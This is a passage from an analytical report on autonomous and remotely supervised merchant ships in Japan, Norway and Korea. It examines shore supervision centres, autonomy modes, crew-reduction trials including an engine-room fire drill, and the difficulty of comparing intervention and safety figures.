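On the Japanese ships, the crew supervises the software and the shore centres assist. The fixed centre, at the equipment maker Furuno Electric in Nishinomiya, has a desk where two people can watch the whole fleet day and night. A master and a chief engineer in separate booths can help one ship with its voyage plan or a technical fault. A senior navigator and a senior engineer sit at a central table and make the final decisions. The second centre fits in a trailer so staff can tow it to safety in a disaster.

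In a demonstration on 27 March 2026, the fixed centre supported *Genbu* in Tokyo and the ferry in the Seto Inland Sea at the same time. This did not show that one person ashore could supervise collision avoidance on both ships. A centre can also change a ship's course under way by sending it a new route, which is closer to ISO's strategic or tactical control than to remote steering.

The Norwegian trial covers more ships but a different function. Its name, "Chief-to-Shore", refers to the chief engineer, whose job already consists largely of monitoring automated systems. Kongsberg said full approval would come after a period of testing, with DNV and the Norwegian Maritime Authority overseeing it. Workboat365's *Massterly Reaches Three-Vessel Remote Supervision Milestone* gives these dates:

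- July 2025: approval to operate one vessel from shore;
- October 2025: approval for two vessels per operator;
- February 2026: the start of a trial with three.

Adding one ship at a time is a sensible precaution, but the three-ship trial is evidence about engineering, and bridge crews on board still handled navigation. Two crew members were on the bridge of *Therese* during the first shift. Kenneth Vestly, the technician ashore, told Workboat365 that the tools help but "it's the dialogue with the crew that makes it work". If he is right, the result may not hold once the crew has left, because the technician would lose one of the best sources of information about the ship.

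Kongsberg says the Horten centre can also take remote control of *Yara Birkeland* if necessary. A ConOps would have to state when the centre may do so and whether the bridge crew or the operator ashore has priority.

Kongsberg expected Reach Remote, a new vessel concept from its subsea division, to join the centre's fleet in 2024. The trial in February 2026 involved only *Yara Birkeland* and the two ASKO ships.

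In Ocean Infinity's surveillance work in the Middle East, a small team ashore oversees several vessels and intervenes when required, according to Haagensen, who doesn't say how many vessels each operator supervises. Haagensen acknowledges that this arrangement places heavier demands on equipment, because nobody can go and fix a fault immediately, and that the company has to design recovery procedures in advance.

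### What starts a change of mode

The Japanese consortium has published the most detailed scheme for changing modes, with five "statuses" defined by whether a person's hands, eyes and mind are engaged. "Hands" means working the controls, "eyes" means following how the system collects information, analyses it and plans, and "mind" means judging whether the system's actions are sound.

| Status | Hands | Eyes | Mind |
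|---|---|---|---|
| Full autonomous | Off | Off | Off |
| Monitoring, mind on | Off | Off | On |
| Monitoring with approval | Off | On | On |
| Track control | Off or on | On | On |
| Manual | On | On | On |

The status, which determines how attentive a person has to be, changes during a voyage with the sea area and the conditions. A central program checks the navigation, engine and communication systems and sets the level of autonomy, under the authority of the master. The DFFAS+ Consortium also defines navigation modes, which determine what the equipment has to do at each stage of the voyage. These stages include unberthing, leaving the pier, leaving harbour and sailing along the coast.

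The software steers in both of the first two statuses, but with "mind on" there is no margin before the status drops, so a person has to keep the system in mind. This resembles the timing rule described earlier, but the slides don't give the margin in minutes.

The consortium groups track control and manual steering under "Fallback". Under the Code, both could be ordinary modes. A Japanese company applying for approval under the Code would have to relabel them. Otherwise, its operators could treat a routine handover as an emergency.

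Satoru Kuwahara, director of the MEGURI project, gives two triggers for human intervention: heavy traffic with a much higher risk of collision, and a decline in the system's stability. He is quoted in *MEGURI2040 Fully Autonomous Ship Program Solving Social Issues by Developing World-leading Technologies* (2026) from NYK, a shipping company that plays a leading part in the programme. Both triggers are sensible, but a concept of operations (ConOps) would need measurable thresholds for them.

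Polaris and its partners want to work out such thresholds for the ore carrier. They signed their agreement in June 2026, and MarineLink's *ABS and Partners to Develop Conditional Unmanned Bridge* (2026) describes how they divide the study:

- Polaris analyses how its ships operate and derives figures from real crews, including how long people take to respond.
- Avikus, which makes navigation software, defines the operational concept and the technical requirements.
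- HD Hyundai Heavy Industries works out what to change in the ship's design.
- ABS, an American classification society, reviews safety and looks for gaps between the concept and existing rules.

Response times are the right place to start, provided the partners use the longest ones and include those of crew members who were asleep. The ship is also a favourable case because it spends much of its time in open ocean, where there are few other ships. But it can carry about 325,000 tonnes, and a loaded ship of that size needs a great deal of room to turn or stop, so the software has to alert the crew early.

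The result will be a technical publication rather than a voyage. Avikus expects the unmanned bridge to be the first kind of autonomous shipping to reach the market under the Code, but it is a supplier forecasting the market for its own product. The company can build on a navigation support system already in service, which has DNV approval and is standard equipment on new HD Hyundai ships, according to The Maritime Executive's *Polaris Evaluates "Unmanned Bridge" for Open-Ocean Navigation*.

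### Why the crews are still on board

The Norwegian project is well behind its original timetable. Kongsberg announced that *Yara Birkeland* would start with a crew in 2018, move to remote operation in 2019 and be capable of fully autonomous operation from 2020. The ship made its first fully autonomous voyage, under human supervision, in March 2023. Yara, the fertiliser company, later wrote that three people remained on board "owing to regulatory issues" to supervise the ship for safety. Kongsberg also says that people are on the bridge at all times to comply with the law.

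Neither company names the rule. A legal requirement would explain why the crew can't leave, but it wouldn't show that the ship is otherwise ready, because authorities also keep such requirements when they lack evidence that a change is safe. Frikk Sandvik, who coordinates the Chief-to-Shore project, gives another reason for slow progress. Sandvik expected the work to be all about technology but found it harder to change procedures, attitudes and the trust between ship and shore.

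In Japan, keeping a crew is now part of the design. Kuwahara says the foundation's original challenge was a completely unmanned ship, which he considers technically possible but hard to introduce because of the rules it would need. The project therefore settled on an empty bridge with people elsewhere on the ship. According to the consortium's slides, people are also needed because the ship returns to normal operation in an emergency. The Nippon Foundation (2026) still describes its goal as making half of Japan's coastal fleet "crewless" by 2040.

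The advisory panel of the transport ministry (MLIT) has also been cautious about smaller crews. MLIT's *第2回自動運航船検討会（議事概要）* (2024), the minutes of a July 2024 meeting, records one opinion that trials must leave the ship able to return to normal operation at any time, as current law requires. Another opinion was that the phrase "consideration of crewing arrangements" could suggest that the panel had already accepted crew cuts, and the ministry removed the phrase. The June 2025 minutes record a call to suspend the trials or add crew if overwork or safety problems appeared. The ministry promised to monitor the trials and act if necessary.

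The ferry's approval came in two steps. After the first inspection, in July 2025, people still had to take part in every task of the autonomous system. The second, in December, allowed the crew to run the system without its developers on board. JST, Japan's science and technology agency, reported that the operator still planned to wait until the crew knew the system better before making full use of the autonomous functions. The date of certification therefore shows when a company may start using a mode, but it doesn't show how much the company uses it.

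In the longer term, the consortium aims to reduce the crew. On a coastal ship of 749 gross tonnage or more, two people normally share each of three watches. If the system replaced one person in each pair, the ship would need three watchkeepers instead of six. The chief engineer would move to a shore centre and another engineer would stay on board.

### A fire with six people on board

A smaller crew has to cope with emergencies as well as ordinary watches. In *船上の減員体制を想定した機関室火災対応訓練*, Sakurai, of the consultancy Japan Marine Science, reports a test of this on *Genbu*. In October 2025, while the ship was moored, six people instead of the usual eight or nine practised responding to an engine-room fire. Their target was to close the openings, account for everybody and go through the steps for releasing carbon dioxide within ten minutes.

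| Exercise | Time to gas release | Headcount before release |
|---|---|---|
| First run | 7 min 27 s | Yes |
| Second run, with stricter checks | 7 min 28 s | Yes |
| Third run, with an injured engineer | 11 min 32 s | None recorded |

In the third run, the first engineer was "injured" and out of contact. The others had to search for the engineer while fighting the fire, and the chain of command became confused. The log contains no order to release the gas and no headcount. The missing headcount is more serious than the extra minute and a half, because carbon dioxide can kill anyone left in the space.

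Sakurai concludes that six people can manage the basic scenario with the existing equipment, but that complicated emergencies may need equipment that physically prevents mistakes. The six included the chief engineer, who directed the gas release, so moving that engineer ashore, as the consortium's long-term plan proposes, would require another test with the remaining crew. A real fire at sea would probably be harder to handle, since the crew knew a drill was coming and the ship was tied up.

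This evidence is unusually useful for a ConOps because Sakurai published the failed exercise along with the successful ones. It also shows why a crew size based on normal operation and a single emergency may be too low.

### Hours, distances and manoeuvres

In February and March 2022, during a trial in the programme's first stage, the container ship *Suzaku* sailed from Tokyo to Tsu-Matsusaka and back through some of Japan's busiest waters. The consortium has published detailed figures for the trial.

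| | Outward | Return |
|---|---|---|
| Distance | 207.5 nautical miles | 216.4 nautical miles |
| Duration | 20 h 10 min | 19 h 38 min |
| Time the system was running | 19 h 39 min | 19 h 34 min |
| "Unmanned navigation rate" | 97.4% | 99.7% |
| Avoidance manoeuvres | 107 | 34 |

The "unmanned navigation rate" is the time the system was running divided by the duration of the voyage. On the outward voyage, the system ran for 19 h 39 min out of 20 h 10 min, a rate of 97.4%. The rate doesn't show whether the other 31 minutes were one long interruption or many short ones, or what caused them.

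The number of manoeuvres is more informative, because 141 in under 40 hours is a demanding test. But even if all of them were safe and correct, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 2% at the 95% confidence level. At the rate of manoeuvres on this trip, that would be roughly one failure every 13 hours. The outward voyage also needed three times as many manoeuvres as the return, so a company could get a much better result by testing on a quiet day than on a busy one.

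*Yara Birkeland* builds up experience more slowly. Yara reported an average of two and a half sailings a week, each lasting about an hour. If each sailing is one voyage, that makes about 130 voyages and 130 hours a year. It would take more than two years without a failure to show with 95% confidence that fewer than 1% of the ship's voyages fail. Even then, the evidence would apply only to an 11-mile route that the crew knows well.

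Long ocean voyages provide many more hours of operation, but companies may measure something else. MarineLink reports that an Avikus system controlled the course and speed of a 325,000-ton ore carrier on several voyages between Singapore and Brazil. The published result is a fuel saving, verified by a method that the Korean classification society certified. It does not show how often the officers on the bridge had to correct the system.

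### Why intervention figures are hard to compare

Suppose a watchkeeper on a 20-hour voyage approves 20 turns that the software proposes, changes the route twice and steers by hand once, for ten minutes. One company might count only manual steering and report one intervention. Another might add the route changes and report three, and a third might also include the approvals and report 23. All three could also say that the ship was autonomous for 99.2% of the voyage. A published figure should therefore come with a definition of "intervention", the ship's mode and the reason for each takeover.

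The reason for a takeover matters because a crew may take over as planned before a harbour, which is not a failure, or because the software failed to detect a boat. If a company reports only accidents, its figures omit the collisions that the crew prevented, which makes the software look safer than it is.

Fixed routes also limit the evidence. The Japanese ships cover a useful range of conditions. The ferry sails among islands and through heavy traffic, while *Hokuren Maru No. 2* meets fog and fishing boats on a round trip of about 1,600 kilometres. But each ship has its own combination of sensors and planners, so a good record on one doesn't necessarily mean another will perform as well.

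MLIT's *MEGURIの４隻の実証運航で検証する事項* lists data to collect in the trials that would answer many of these questions, including traffic, weather, visibility, the state of the navigation equipment, responses to alarms and what the crew was doing. The ministry wants to know whether the ships could sail without trouble and how the crew's workload changed. It scheduled an interim report on workload to its panel for 5 August 2026. These results matter particularly for the plan to halve the number of watchkeepers, because supervising software can take as much attention as doing the tasks it replaces.

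Workload data still won't reveal every near miss, since crews and companies may hesitate to report their own mistakes. Confidential reporting in Singapore may help. In August 2026, its port authority and Ocean Infinity announced a trial of autonomous and remote operations in port waters, according to CNA's *MPA, Ocean Infinity to trial autonomous and remote marine operations* (2026). At the same event, Singapore launched a confidential system for reporting near misses in the maritime industry. If the operators in the trial use it, governments could learn about failures that companies would leave out of a press release. IMO needs this kind of evidence from its experience-building phase.
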